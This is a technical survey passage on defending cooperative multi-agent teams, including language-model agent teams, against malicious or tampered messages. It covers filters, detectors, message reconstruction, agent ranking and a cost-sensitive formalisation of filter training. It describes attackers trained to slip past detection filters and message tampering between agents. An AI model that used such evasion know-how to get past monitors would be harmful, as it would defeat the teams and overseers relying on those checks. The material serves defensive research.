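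The receiver computes a probability for each way of assigning one of the three hypotheses to every neighbour. Its confidence in a sender is the sum of the probabilities of all assignments in which that sender is truthful. The receiver multiplies each sender's contribution by this confidence before combining the messages, so a message with a confidence of 0.1 has a tenth of its normal influence.

Mitchell and colleagues tested how much comparing messages with each other improves detection. Six agents each saw a 9-by-9-pixel part of a 32-by-32-pixel image and exchanged messages to decide whether it showed an airplane or a car. The researchers compared a filter that judged each message alone with one that judged the messages jointly. Neither was trained on examples of attacks. They then trained an attacker to keep its messages within the normal range so that the single-message filter would accept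 them. With no filter, this attacker raised the team's average loss, a measure of error, by 0.314. The increase was 0.312 with the single-message filter and 0.008 with the joint filter. The team classified 54 percent of the images correctly with the single-message filter, barely better than guessing, and 73.5 percent with the joint filter.

The joint filter did much worse against an attacker that had trained against it. Accuracy fell to 63.5 percent, compared with 76.2 percent without an attacker. Mitchell and colleagues point out that no filter can catch every attack without interfering with honest teams, because a capable attacker can make its messages as similar to honest ones as necessary. They propose judging a filter by the most damage an undetected attack can do. This is a better standard than the detection rate, since a message nearly identical to the honest one is hard to catch but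 usually does little harm.

The filter also needs an upper limit on the number of malicious agents. In a neighbourhood of eight, there are $3^8 = 6{,}561$ possible assignments of the hypotheses, but only 17 if at most one agent is malicious. Setting the limit too low reduced accuracy sharply. With eight agents, two of them malicious, accuracy was 57.8 percent under a limit of one and 74.8 percent under a limit of two. Setting it too high had little effect. With one malicious agent, accuracy was 76.8 percent under a limit of one and 75.1 percent under a limit of three.

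In a second experiment, six reinforcement-learning agents had to cover a grid, and one of them was self-interested, as in Blumenkamp and Prorok's earlier work. The table gives the share of free cells that the six agents together had covered after 58 steps, the time an ideal team would need to cover them all.

| Situation | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| All agents cooperative | 71.9% | 70.4% |
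| Attacker trained without the filter | 44.5% | 64.9% |
| Attacker trained against the filter | 52.6% | 56.5% |

The filter barely reduced the honest team's performance. Mitchell and colleagues attribute the remaining loss in the second row to the self-interested agent's poor coverage of the grid for the team, not to its messages. The last row suggests that much of the filter's benefit comes from restricting the attacker, since an attacker that has to get past the filter does less damage than an unrestricted one, even when the team turns the filter off.

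Most of the attackers in these tests had learned their messages, so Xue and colleagues are wrong to dismiss this method as a defence against random attacks. Its confidence weights fit any graph neural network that adds up neighbours' messages, not only the attention-based systems to which they say it is limited. The method does require messages that describe nearby surroundings and come from similar agents whose relative positions are known. On the Overseer map, the Roaches usually observe nothing that correlates with the Overseer's report, so there would be little to compare.

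### The receiver's own view and the sender's past

Research on self-driving cars has gone further in using what the receiver perceives. In collaborative perception, vehicles share sensor features to detect objects that some of them can't see. This research doesn't use reinforcement learning, but the detection problem is similar. In *Malicious Agent Detection for Robust Multi-Agent Collaborative Perception* (2023), the receiving vehicle detects objects once with its own data alone and once with a sender's message added, then measures how much the two results disagree. It also tests whether an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then restores it, can reproduce the resulting features as well as it reproduces benign ones.

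Each test compares its result with a collection of benign cases to get a p-value, which is roughly the share of benign cases that look at least as unusual. The receiver then uses the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to decide whether to accuse the sender. At a level of 5 percent, it makes an accusation if one p-value is at most 2.5 percent or both are at most 5 percent. If the p-values are accurate, the receiver accuses an honest sender no more than 5 percent of the time. The share of accusations that are wrong can be much higher. If one sender in twenty were malicious and the receiver detected 90 percent of them, a 5 percent false-alarm rate would make about half of the accusations wrong.

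Checking messages against the receiver's own view works least well where the receiver sees least, which is also where it most needs messages. In *GCP*, Tao, Hu and colleagues (2025) demonstrate an attack that concentrates its changes in areas the victim perceives poorly. Defences that check a single moment often miss it. Their defence also examines how detected objects move over time, because a false object that looks plausible in one frame may move unnaturally across frames. Past messages help against intermittent attackers too, because the honest ones provide a reference for checking the others. Tao and colleagues report results up to 34.69 percent better than the best earlier defences under their new attack, and 5 to 8 percent better under other attacks.

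On the Overseer map, a record of past messages would expose an Overseer whose reported Reapers jumped across the map in a single step. The record wouldn't expose an Overseer that reported the wrong place from the start and then moved the imaginary Reapers at a realistic speed. A Roach's observations would reveal that lie, but only once the Roach had reached the reported place and found it empty.

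Using additional evidence also takes time and computation. *Towards High Semantic Fidelity* (2026) objects that defences such as Xue and colleagues' filter, ADMAC and AME add stages to communication and make training and deployment more computationally demanding. ADMAC trains a classifier to identify malicious messages, while AME uses different combinations of the messages. The objection is weak for the detector alone, because a network of its size needs fewer than ten thousand multiplications per three-number message. Storing a history for every sender, or repeating a calculation for each one, adds more overhead.

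### Ranking whole agents

*BARD-MARL* (Murimi, 2026) addresses which agents to stop trusting, rather than which messages are malicious. Its agents are traffic lights in a simulated city grid, where a communication system called BayesG learns which neighbours' information each light should use. BARD-MARL does not change BayesG. It records a complete run, gives every light a suspicion score and ranks the lights by that score.

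BARD-MARL takes part of its evidence from how each traffic light behaves. It sorts all observations into eight groups and draws a graph for each light. Each node pairs an observation group with an action, and each edge records how often the light moved from one pair to another. A light stuck on one phase can have at most eight nodes, whereas a working light may have many more. The method describes each graph by features such as its size and the unpredictability of its transitions, and adds statistics on rewards, actions and observations.

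The rest of the evidence comes from communication. BayesG computes a probability $q$ that a light will use a given neighbour's information, and its training favours a value of 0.2. BARD-MARL measures the departure from this value as

$$q \ln\frac{q}{0.2} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{0.8},$$

which is 0 at $q = 0.2$ and about 0.22 at $q = 0.5$. It sums the result over neighbours and averages it over time. To find unusual lights, it uses an Isolation Forest, an algorithm that divides the data at random over and over. Unusual points tend to end up alone after only a few divisions. One version of BARD-MARL averages the behaviour and communication scores with equal weight, and another gives all the features to a single Isolation Forest.

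Murimi tested four attacks on grids of 25 and 100 traffic lights. The attacks inverted the reported queues, added noise to the observations, fixed a light on one phase, or made several lights aim for the same phase. The table shows the AUC-ROC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad light ranks as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5. Each figure is an average over runs with 10, 20 and 30 percent bad lights.

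| Lights | Evidence | Inverted observations | Noise | Fixed phase | Coordinated phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | Behaviour only | 0.589 | 0.541 | 0.584 | 0.602 |
| 25 | Communication only | 0.719 | 0.538 | 0.289 | 0.324 |
| 25 | Both, averaged | 0.752 | 0.530 | 0.364 | 0.392 |
| 25 | Both, one Isolation Forest | 0.636 | 0.488 | 0.592 | 0.607 |
| 25 | Message consistency | 0.736 | – | 0.551 | 0.608 |
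| 100 | Behaviour only | 0.503 | 0.524 | 0.895 | 0.880 |
| 100 | Communication only | 0.331 | 0.348 | 0.340 | 0.341 |
| 100 | Both, averaged | 0.388 | 0.411 | 0.742 | 0.721 |
| 100 | Both, one Isolation Forest | 0.571 | 0.541 | 0.905 | 0.889 |
| 100 | Unusual observations | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.705 | 0.713 |

The most useful evidence depends on the attack. On the large grid, behaviour reveals lights with fixed or coordinated phases, but for inverted or noisy observations, a simple check for statistically unusual observations works better than any version of BARD-MARL. The communication score is especially unreliable. With inverted observations, it ranks malicious lights as more suspicious than honest ones on the small grid but less suspicious on the large one. Reversing the ranking would change a score of 0.331 to 0.669, but a defender who doesn't know the attack can't know when to reverse it.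 On the small grid, a simple message-consistency check averaged 0.632 over the three attacks on which Murimi ran it, compared with 0.612 for the single Isolation Forest.

The best individual results look much stronger. With 10 percent bad lights, the single Isolation Forest reached 0.982 on the large grid for both fixed and coordinated phases, and the best version on the small grid reached 0.843 for inverted observations and 0.917 for coordinated phases. But the method was given the true share of bad lights and flagged exactly that many. Even with this information, more than two of every ten lights it flagged on the large grid were honest. Nobody would know the true share in a real city, and Murimi leaves the choice of a threshold to future work.

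These attacks also alter observations and actions, not the messages themselves. A light with corrupted observations can still send false information to a neighbour, because its messages are based on those observations, but the results don't measure how well the method finds an agent that only sends false messages. Such an agent can behave normally while the teammates it misleads behave strangely, so a ranking based on behaviour could flag those teammates instead.

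Murimi also tried cutting the communication links of flagged lights. This helped in some conditions but did not meet his preset success criteria across all of them, and it did statistically significant harm in one condition with noisy observations. *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (2026) points out that screening messages cannot undo damage from an agent's actions. For example, a light stuck on red holds up traffic whether or not its neighbours receive its messages. If a flagged light is honest, cutting its links also deprives its neighbours of correct information about approaching traffic.

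## Reconstructing the original message

The message reconstructor takes a flagged message and estimates what the sender's message policy originally produced. Xue and colleagues use a network of the same size as the detector. Like the detector, the reconstructor uses only the content of one message at a time.

The reconstructor learns from pairs of messages. For every altered message $m'$, the simulator can supply the original $m$ that the malicious agent would otherwise have sent. Training adjusts the reconstructor $g_r$ to minimise the average squared error:

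$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert m - g_r(m')\rVert^2\big]$$

If the original message was 2 and the reconstructor's estimate is 1.5, the squared error is 0.25. The squared error is the only term in the filter's combined training objective that contains the reconstructor's parameters, so the reconstructor learns to get close to the original message, whether or not this raises the team return.

### What squared error can achieve

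Different originals can lead to the same altered message. If the attacker adds a random number, a received 2.5 may have started as 0.1 with a large addition or as 0.9 with a smaller one. The reconstructor has to give a single answer $c$ for all of these cases. For a message of one number, its expected squared error splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[(m-c)^2 \mid m'] = \mathrm{Var}(m \mid m') + \big(\mathbb{E}[m \mid m'] - c\big)^2$$

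The first part is the uncertainty about the original that remains after the altered message arrives, and no choice of $c$ affects it. The second part is zero when $c$ equals $\mathbb{E}[m \mid m']$, the average of all originals that could have led to $m'$, weighted by their probability. This average is the best possible output, so a bigger network or more training data can only bring the reconstructor closer to it. The same holds for each number in a longer message.

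Xue and colleagues give no numerical example, but an invented one shows what this means. Suppose original messages follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The attacker adds an independent, normally distributed number with mean 2 and variance 0.25. Received messages then have a mean of 2 and a variance of 1.25, and the originals account for 80 percent of that variance. The best estimate subtracts the average attack and keeps 80 percent of the rest:

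$$\mathbb{E}[m \mid m'] = 0.8\,(m' - 2)$$

The reconstructor repairs a received message of 2.5 by changing it to 0.4. The remaining error has a variance of $1 \times 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.2$, so a repaired message is typically off by about 0.45, while an unrepaired one is too high by 2 on average. If a receiver takes the wrong action whenever a message is more than 0.7 too high, it would do so more than 99 percent of the time with unrepaired messages and about 6 percent of the time with repaired ones.

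The average size of the attack doesn't affect this result. If the attacker added 200 on average instead of 2, with the same variance, the reconstructor would subtract 200 and have the same error. The part of the change that the reconstructor can't predict limits the repair. With Xue and colleagues' attacker, some of that part comes from the random draws, and the rest comes from the agent's history and incoming message, which the attacker uses but the reconstructor doesn't have.

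A very damaging attack can thus be easy to undo, as long as the attacker's behavior doesn't change. If the attacker in the example switched to subtracting 2, an original 0 would arrive as −2 and the reconstructor would turn it into −3.2, which is farther from the original than the unrepaired message.

The average can also be a message that no benign agent would send. Suppose an Overseer sends −1 when the Reapers are in the west and 1 when they are in the east, and an altered message leaves both equally likely. The output with the lowest expected squared error is 0, with an error of 1. Guessing −1 or 1 has an expected error of 2, even though it recovers the original message half the time. The Roaches might interpret 0 as the middle of the map. In NDQ, where entries near zero carry little information, they might act as if the Overseer had nothing to report.

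### Honest messages in the training data

The detector sometimes flags benign messages, and a reconstructor trained only on malicious ones would alter them too. In the example, it would turn a benign 0 into −1.6. To make the reconstructor more tolerant of the detector's errors, Xue and colleagues also train it to reproduce benign messages unchanged.

The reconstructor isn't told which kind of message it has received, so its best output is a mixture:

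$$g(m') = p\,\mathbb{E}[m \mid m', \text{malicious}] + (1-p)\,m'$$

Here $p$ is the probability that a training message with content $m'$ is malicious. Suppose a third of the training messages are malicious. If the received message is 0, $p$ is only about 8 percent, because 0 is much more common among honest messages. The output is −0.13, so a false alarm on this message would do little harm. If the received message is 2.5, which is rare among honest messages, $p$ is about 90 percent and the output is 0.61 instead of 0.4.

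This protection slightly weakens the repair of obvious attacks, and it weakens the repair of ordinary-looking malicious messages more. If a received 0 is malicious, the original was −1.6 on average, so an output of −0.13 corrects little of the error.

The formula also implies that an ideal reconstructor wouldn't need the detector. Both the probability $p$ and the detector's flag depend on the message's content, so the flag adds no information. An ideal reconstructor would achieve the lowest squared error by processing every message, because the conditional average is always at least as accurate as the unchanged message. A real network is less accurate and would slightly distort every honest message, which is a practical reason to keep a detector. Xue and colleagues' test without the detector doesn't show whether a real network needs one, because they repaired the message of one randomly chosen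 agent instead of all messages.

Some attacks are hard for this reconstructor to reverse, though they would be easy to reverse if the malicious agent were identified. Suppose the attacker flips the sign of every message it sends, and honest messages are distributed symmetrically around zero. The flipped messages then have the same distribution as the honest ones. If a third of the messages are malicious, the best output for a received message $m'$ is $-\tfrac{1}{3}m' + \tfrac{2}{3}m' = \tfrac{1}{3}m'$. A received 1.5 therefore becomes 0.5 whether or not it was flipped. This weakens an honest message and leaves a flipped one with the wrong sign, since its original value was −1.5.

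### When nothing of the original is left

An attacker can also send a message unrelated to the honest one. The received message then contains no information about the original, so the best estimate is the average message, $\mathbb{E}[m]$. In the example without benign training messages, the reconstructor would output 0 whatever it received, with an error variance of 1, the full variance of the originals. This still removes the attacker's influence on the content, but it can't recover the sender's information. The Roaches would no longer go to a false location, but they wouldn't know where the Reapers were.

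Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense* that correcting messages, as Xue and colleagues do, is "not quite practical", because a useful message must tell the receiver something it doesn't know, and an attacker may have replaced exactly that part. Like Sun and colleagues, they assume that an attacker can change a message without limit. Their method, ADMAC, reduces the influence of unreliable messages instead of repairing them.

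The objection holds for full replacement, but repair can be possible even when the receiver doesn't know the original message. In the example with the added number, the reconstructor could remove 80 percent of the uncertainty because the altered message still depended on the original.

Xue and colleagues' weighted rule, $m' = (1-\omega)m + \omega\delta$, covers the range between these cases. Suppose the adversarial number $\delta$ is independent of the original and also has a variance of 1. The error variance after the best repair is then

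$$\frac{\omega^2}{(1-\omega)^2 + \omega^2}.$$

| Weight of the adversarial number | Error variance after repair |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 |

Even some of the attacks in Yu and colleagues' experiments leave usable information about the original message. One attack adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to learned messages whose entries lie between −1 and 1. If the original entries are spread evenly over that range, a simple linear repair reduces the uncertainty about each entry, measured as variance, from 0.33 to 0.14.

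Another attack, the fast gradient sign method, uses the receivers' networks to decide whether to add 1 to each entry of a message or subtract 1 from it. The change is large but reversible. A positive result means the attacker added 1, and a negative result means it subtracted 1, so a received 0.7 must have been −0.3. If the attacker doesn't cut the results back to the permitted range, a reconstructor could recover every entry of a message known to be malicious.

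One of the attacks Yu and colleagues use to generate training data for ADMAC replaces messages with uniform random numbers, from which no reconstructor could recover anything. They also acknowledge that the reliability of a message is hard to judge when it carries unique information, and that ADMAC is less robust in such cases.

Xue and colleagues' only direct evidence on the quality of the repairs comes from the attack on the three Banelings. The reconstructed messages were similar to the originals, and agent 1 returned to the action it would have chosen without the attack. The reconstructor may have recovered the originals from traces left in the altered messages. But NDQ keeps most messages near zero, so the originals may have been close to the average message. If so, a reconstructor that always output the average would have looked just as good. They compared their reconstructor with random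 output, which performed poorly, but not with a constant average. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much of the benefit came from recovering the sender's information and how much from removing the attacker's.

### Earlier messages and other agents

When an altered message contains too little information about the original, a reconstructor could use earlier messages from the same sender. Two systems do something similar when messages fail to arrive. In *Succinct and Robust Multi-Agent Communication With Temporal Message Control* (2020), a receiver can keep using a delivered message for a limited number of steps if later ones are lost. *QMNet* (2023) predicts the missing message from the last one, without extra communication. If no new message arrives, it applies the prediction function again to its own output. During training, the function learns how the environment changes and how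 the agents behave, so it could, for instance, update the position of a moving enemy.

In the invented example, suppose consecutive originals have a correlation of 0.9 and the last one arrived unaltered. This reduces the variance of the next original from 1 to $1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$ before the reconstructor uses the altered message. Full replacement would then leave an error variance of 0.19 instead of 1. But the last unaltered message helps less as it gets older. If each message depends on the past only through the one before it, the error variance rises to 0.65 after five replaced messages in a row and to 0.88 after ten. If the Overseer alters messages from the first step, the reconstructor has no earlier unaltered messages to use.

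Malicious messages are also harder to handle than lost ones because the receiver can easily tell when a message is missing. If the detector fails to flag a malicious message, a prediction based on it will repeat the false information.

Messages from other agents can help in the same way if their observations overlap with the sender's. A teammate's honest message with a correlation of 0.9 would also reduce the variance to 0.19, and a new one would arrive at every step, but it is difficult to know which teammates to believe.

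A sender's behaviour is another possible source of information about its original message. Mitchell and colleagues suggest using the known cooperative policy to check whether an agent's actions fit the observations it claims to have made. They propose this for detection, but it could also help with reconstruction, especially against Xue and colleagues' attacker, which leaves the malicious agent's actions unchanged. If a Baneling's policy moves it west only when the Hydralisk is there, its message can be inferred from its movement. However, this works only if someone can see the sender, and the Roaches are usually too far from the Overseer.

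Receivers can also learn to cope without the missing information. In one experiment in *Correcting Experience Replay for Multi-Agent Communication* (2020), a quarter of the messages to an agent arrived as zeros, but the agent still learned an effective policy. It could observe its own velocity, so it may have learned to keep moving towards the target it was already heading for. Training with missing messages also made the team much more robust to them in later tests. Xue and colleagues' receivers learned their policies before the attack and the filter were introduced, so an average message may confuse them even though it contains nothing malicious. Random losses are also easier to handle than an attacker that destroys information when the team needs it most.

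### Spreading information across a longer message

Senders can make repair easier by repeating information. Suppose the sender in the example sends its number $n$ times, and the attack adds an independent random number to each copy. The error variance after the best repair is $1/(1+4n)$, which is 0.2 for one copy and 0.024 for ten.

*Towards High Semantic Fidelity* uses a less wasteful form of redundancy. Its system, Herm, assigns long vectors to entities, attributes and values, such as an enemy, its health and a particular health level. The sender joins related vectors through circular convolution, which the receiver can approximately reverse, and adds up the results for everything it reports. To read an enemy's health, the receiver reverses the steps for "enemy" and "health" and picks the known value most similar to the result. The output is always a valid value, so this decoder can't produce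 a meaningless average of two locations.

The information about each value is spread across the whole message, so errors in a few numbers do limited damage. Longer messages also make the reversal more reliable. According to the paper's derivation, the similarity between a recovered vector and the original has a mean of 1 and a variance of $6/D$, where $D$ is the message length, so the standard deviation falls from about 0.31 for 64 numbers to 0.08 for 1,024.

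The paper tests whether message content survives random noise. Across one hundred StarCraft II messages, decoding accuracy rose with message length and was stable above a length of 256. Another experiment applied the encoding to MAIC, an existing method whose agents send lists of action values. The table shows success rates in percent without noise and with the strongest noise, which had a standard deviation twice the typical largest entry of a message. Hallway is a small coordination task, and the StarCraft II scenario is more complex.

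| Message format | Hallway, no noise | Hallway, strongest noise | StarCraft II, no noise | StarCraft II, strongest noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original MAIC messages | 100 | 20.0 | 78.8 | 16.6 |
| Encoded, length 256 | 98.4 | 44.6 | – | – |
| Encoded, length 512 | 100 | 85.5 | – | – |
| Encoded, length 1,024 | 100 | 100 | 70.6 | 34.6 |

In Hallway, a long enough encoding made the team immune to the noise. In StarCraft II, the lists of action values were much longer and harder to decode accurately, so the encoding lowered the success rate when there was no noise. Under the strongest noise, however, it doubled the success rate.

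An attacker can choose changes that do more damage than random noise. Herm's tests against gradient-based attacks measured only the team's success, not whether the messages' content survived. The strongest single-step attack lowered Herm's success rate from 100 to 92.7 percent in one version of Hallway, but from 67.2 to 18.6 percent in one StarCraft II scenario. None of the tests replaced messages completely. If the attacker that Xue and colleagues describe learns to use the code, redundancy offers no protection, because the attacker can encode a false location as well as a true one.

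### Asking the sender again

A receiver could also ask for the message again, but this takes time. *Succinct and Robust Multi-Agent Communication With Temporal Message Control* points out that standard internet protocols can wait up to several seconds before resending lost data, while a self-driving car must act immediately. CommNet, TarMAC and NDQ also have no built-in way to request that a message be resent.

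*SAIGuard* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to teams of language-model agents that exchange text. These agents are ready-made language models that didn't learn to communicate through the multi-agent training described earlier. Before an agent acts on a message, SAIGuard represents the message and each agent's state as vectors. A graph neural network then estimates how the message would affect the team as it spread, and a decoder tries to reproduce the resulting states. The decoder was trained only on normal runs, so a large reconstruction error suggests that something is wrong. SAIGuard flags a message if the error for any agent or for the whole system exceeds the median error in normal runs by more than about 4.4 times the typical deviation from that median. It uses the reconstructed states only to detect suspicious messages, not to replace them.

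If an attacker has altered a message between two agents, SAIGuard discards it and has the sender write a new one. It assumes the sender is benign and the tampering happened in transit. It blocks malicious messages from outside the team.

Shi and colleagues tested this with eight agents answering multiple-choice questions while an attacker altered messages in transit. Averaged over four communication networks, SAIGuard reduced the attack's success rate from 13.99 percent to zero and raised the team's accuracy from 77.65 to 88.96 percent. BlindGuard, a defence that isolates suspicious agents, did almost as well, with 0.78 percent attack success and 88.14 percent accuracy. The experiments that removed parts of SAIGuard removed only detection steps, so they don't show how much rewriting the messages contributed.

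Rewriting works here because the sender still has the original information and is willing to share it. If the attacker controls the sender, the second message will be malicious too. Repeated requests could help somewhat against Xue and colleagues' attacker, which draws a new random vector each time. In the invented example, ten answers about the same original message would reduce the error variance to 0.024, just as ten copies would. But an attacker could prevent this by giving the same false answer every time.

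Getting a useful correction can be difficult even when nobody is malicious. *Beyond Perfect Teammates* (2026) studies language-model agents whose colleagues are unreliable. The main agent may fail to notice a problem, find the exchange that caused it, work out what went wrong or use the correct diagnosis. In the experiments, the main agent received increasingly specific help, up to the corrective action itself. When a colleague had used the wrong evidence, supplying the corrective action brought four of six models close to their performance with reliable colleagues, but Mistral-Small-4 and Qwen3.5-9B remained far below theirs. When a colleague had left out an important item, all six models came close.

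## Training the filter as a sequential decision problem

A detector that labels every message correctly isn't necessarily the best one for the team. Some malicious messages change no action, so missing them does no harm. Other mistakes do a lot of harm, but only later. In the predator-prey task on which Xue and colleagues test CommNet, three predators hunt six prey on a 7-by-7 grid, and each predator sees only the 3-by-3 area around it. A catch earns the team 10 points, but only if at least two nearby predators attempt it at once. If a malicious message sends a predator the wrong way, the team doesn't lose points until several steps later, when another predator reaches a prey and has no partner.

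For this reason, Xue and colleagues train the filter to maximise the team return under attack, and use labels and original messages only to help with training.

### The defender's decision problem

Xue and colleagues state the objective but don't write out the decision problem behind it. The formalisation below is not theirs but follows from their set-up.

At each step $t$, the agents' frozen message policies compute the original messages $\mathbf{m}_t$. The fixed attacker alters the malicious agent's message, which gives the set $\mathbf{m}'_t$. The detector draws a flag $f_{t,i}$ for each message, and the filter passes on

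$$\hat m_{t,i} = \begin{cases} g_r(m'_{t,i}) & \text{if } f_{t,i}=1\\ m'_{t,i} & \text{if } f_{t,i}=0\end{cases}$$

where $g_r$ is the reconstructor. The agents then act on what they receive. The defender's problem has these elements:

- The state $x_t = (s_t, \boldsymbol{\tau}_t, \mathbf{m}_t, \mathbf{m}'_t, k)$ contains the state of the environment, the histories of all agents, the original and altered messages, and the identity $k$ of the malicious agent.
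- The filter observes only $\mathbf{m}'_t$, and its detector looks at one message at a time.
- The action is the list of flags $\mathbf{f}_t$, with one 0 or 1 per message.
- The reward is the team reward $r_t$.
- The transitions combine the environment, the frozen agents and the fixed attacker:

$$P(x_{t+1}\mid x_t,\mathbf{f}_t)=\sum_{\mathbf{a}}\pi(\mathbf{a}\mid\boldsymbol{\tau}_t,\hat{\mathbf{m}}_t)\;\mathcal{P}(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,\mathbf{a})\;\mu(\mathbf{m}_{t+1},\mathbf{m}'_{t+1}\mid\boldsymbol{\tau}_{t+1},\hat{\mathbf{m}}_t)$$

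Here $\pi$ is the frozen team's action policy, $\mathcal{P}$ describes the environment, and $\mu$ is the probability that the message policies and the attacker produce the next messages. The flags affect the transitions through $\hat{\mathbf{m}}_t$. If the attacker retrained, $\mu$ would change, and so would the filter's decision problem.

The reconstructor is part of the environment here because it affects what happens after a flag but makes no decisions. It trains alongside the detector, so a flag that is harmful early in training may help later.

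The filter receives only the messages, whereas with the full state it could simply flag agent $k$. Its decision problem is therefore partially observable, and the best decision generally depends on everything observed so far. Xue and colleagues' detector evaluates each message by its content alone, without using this history.

Murimi's BARD-MARL avoids most of this by scoring traffic lights only after a complete run, so a flag cannot change the data it is based on. A message filter, however, has to decide during the episode.

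### When a flag pays off

Suppose first that a message has no consequences beyond the current step. Missing a malicious message costs the team 10, a false alarm costs 1, and correct decisions cost nothing. If the message is malicious with probability $p$, letting it pass costs $10p$ on average and flagging it costs $1-p$. Flagging is cheaper when

$$10p > 1-p, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p > \tfrac{1}{11} \approx 9.1\%.$$

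The filter should therefore flag a message with a 10 percent probability of being malicious, even though it is nine times as likely to be honest. Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001) gives the general rule of choosing the decision with the lowest expected cost, even if another label is more probable. For example, a bank may be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

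In practice, a correctly flagged message still costs something, because the repair is imperfect. If $c_m$ is the cost of a miss, $c_f$ the cost of a false alarm and $c_r$ the remaining cost of a malicious message after repair, the threshold is

$$p^* = \frac{c_f}{c_f + c_m - c_r}.$$

If a repaired malicious message still has a cost of 4, the probability threshold for flagging rises from 1/11 to 1/7, or about 14 percent. If the repaired message did as much damage as the malicious one, flagging would never help. If the reconstructor returned every honest message unchanged, false alarms would do no harm and the filter could flag everything. Both cases violate Elkan's reasonableness conditions, which require a wrong label to cost more than the right one.

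Accurate probabilities do not guarantee good decisions either. Suppose a detector correctly gives a message a 20 percent probability of being malicious. Always flagging such messages costs 0.8 on average. Xue and colleagues' filter flags at random with the detector's probability, so it would flag only 20 percent of them, at an average cost of 1.76. Overestimating the probability would reduce this cost because the filter would flag more of these messages.

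The right threshold also depends on the amount at stake. In Elkan's card example, refusing a fraudulent payment is worth 20 dollars to the bank, and refusing a legitimate one costs it 20 dollars. Approving a fraudulent payment costs the full amount, while approving a legitimate one earns 2 percent of the amount. The bank should therefore refuse a 100-dollar payment if the probability of fraud is above 15 percent, and a 1,000-dollar payment if it is above 4 percent.

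The detector can't observe how much is at stake in each message, whereas a bank can see the amount of each payment. Suppose the same message, with a 15 percent probability of being malicious, occurs equally often in two situations. A false alarm has a loss of 1 in both, while a miss has a loss of 10 in the first and 2 in the second. The best policy flags the message in the first situation and passes it in the second, for an average loss of 0.58. A detector that can't tell the situations apart does best by flagging it in both, for an average loss of 0.85.

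Yu and colleagues train ADMAC's classifier on labels that record whether a message favours the receiver's best action, not whether anyone altered it. An altered message can therefore count as reliable, and an honest one as unreliable. The classifier also receives the receiver's hidden state and observation, so it can give the same message different labels in different situations. But the label is only yes or no, so it doesn't record how much worse the wrong action would be.

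### When a flag changes later states

In a longer episode, the filter should compare returns, not immediate costs. The expected return after flags $\mathbf{f}$ in state $x$ is

$$Q(x,\mathbf{f}) = \mathbb{E}\big[r_t + \gamma V(x_{t+1})\mid x_t=x,\ \mathbf{f}_t=\mathbf{f}\big],$$

where $V$ is the expected return from the next state onward. A flag pays off if, averaged over the states in which the message could have occurred, it leads to a higher $Q$ than letting the message pass.

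If the predator walks the wrong way and the team loses a 10-point catch three steps later, then with $\gamma = 0.99$ the miss carries a penalty of $0.99^3 \times 10 = 9.7$ at the moment of the decision. With a false-alarm penalty of 1, the threshold is 9.3 percent, almost the same as in the one-step case. If the detector were trained only on immediate rewards, the miss would carry no penalty and the detector would let the message pass.

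The value of a flag also depends on the filter's later decisions. Suppose the team earns 10 points only if none of five consecutive malicious messages misleads it. If the filter catches each of the last four with probability 0.95, catching the first is worth $10 \times 0.95^4 = 8.1$ points. If it catches each with probability 0.5, catching the first is worth 0.6 points. With a false-alarm penalty of 1 point, the better filter should flag the first message when the probability that it is malicious exceeds 11 percent, and the worse filter when it exceeds 62 percent. A poor filter therefore gains little reward from improving any single decision, because its other mistakes will probably lose the 10 points anyway.

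Flagging a message also changes the messages that the filter judges later. A predator that receives a repaired message goes somewhere else, sees different cells and sends different reports. The attacker's next message changes too, since it depends on the malicious agent's history and on what that agent receives. As the filter improves, it encounters situations that earlier versions never reached, so training has to keep generating new episodes.

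Yu and colleagues collect their data once, before training the classifier. The agents choose their actions before the program replaces any messages, so the episodes run as if there were no attack. This allows simple supervised learning, but the data contain no situations in which an earlier malicious message has already misled the team.

### The three-part objective

Xue and colleagues train both networks with one formula. In the notation used here, the filter maximises

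$$\begin{aligned}\mathcal{J}(\theta_d,\theta_r) ={}& \mathbb{E}\big[\min(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A)\big]\\ &+ \beta_1\,\mathbb{E}\big[\hat y\cdot\log h_d(m';\theta_d)\big] - \beta_2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert m-g_r(m';\theta_r)\rVert^2\big]\end{aligned}$$

where $\theta_d$ and $\theta_r$ are the parameters of the detector and the reconstructor.

| Term | What it learns from | Network it trains |
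|---|---|---|
| PPO | Team reward | Detector |
| Cross-entropy | True labels | Detector |
| Squared error | Original messages | Reconstructor |

The PPO term treats flags as actions, so $\rho$ is the probability ratio for the chosen flags and $A$ is their advantage. Reversing the sign of the reward in the attacker's formula gives a natural one-step version for the defender:

$$A_t = r_t + \gamma V(x_{t+1}) - V(x_t)$$

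Since the filter doesn't have the full state, $V$ must either be computed from the messages or use information available only in the simulator. In the published notation, the advantage is a function of the messages and the detector's selection.

The cross-entropy term rewards the detector for giving the true label a high probability. The vector $\hat y$ has a 1 for the true category and 0 elsewhere. If the detector gives a malicious message a probability of 0.8 of being malicious, the term is $\log 0.8 = -0.22$. If it gives a benign message the same probability, the term is $\log 0.2 = -1.61$. The labels have to cover benign messages too, because otherwise the detector could get a perfect score by flagging everything. A version of the paper that allows for only one malicious agent avoids this problem by having the detector divide a total probability of 1 among the team's messages and select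 exactly one for repair, so a higher probability for one message leaves less for the others.

Rewards and labels can pull the detector in different directions. With the costs of 10 and 1, consider again a message that is malicious with probability 0.2. Flagging it saves 1.2 points on average, so the reward term favours flagging it every time, while the labels favour a flag probability of 0.2. If $h$ is the flag probability, the two terms together are

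$$1.2\,h + \beta_1\big[0.2\log h + 0.8\log(1-h)\big].$$

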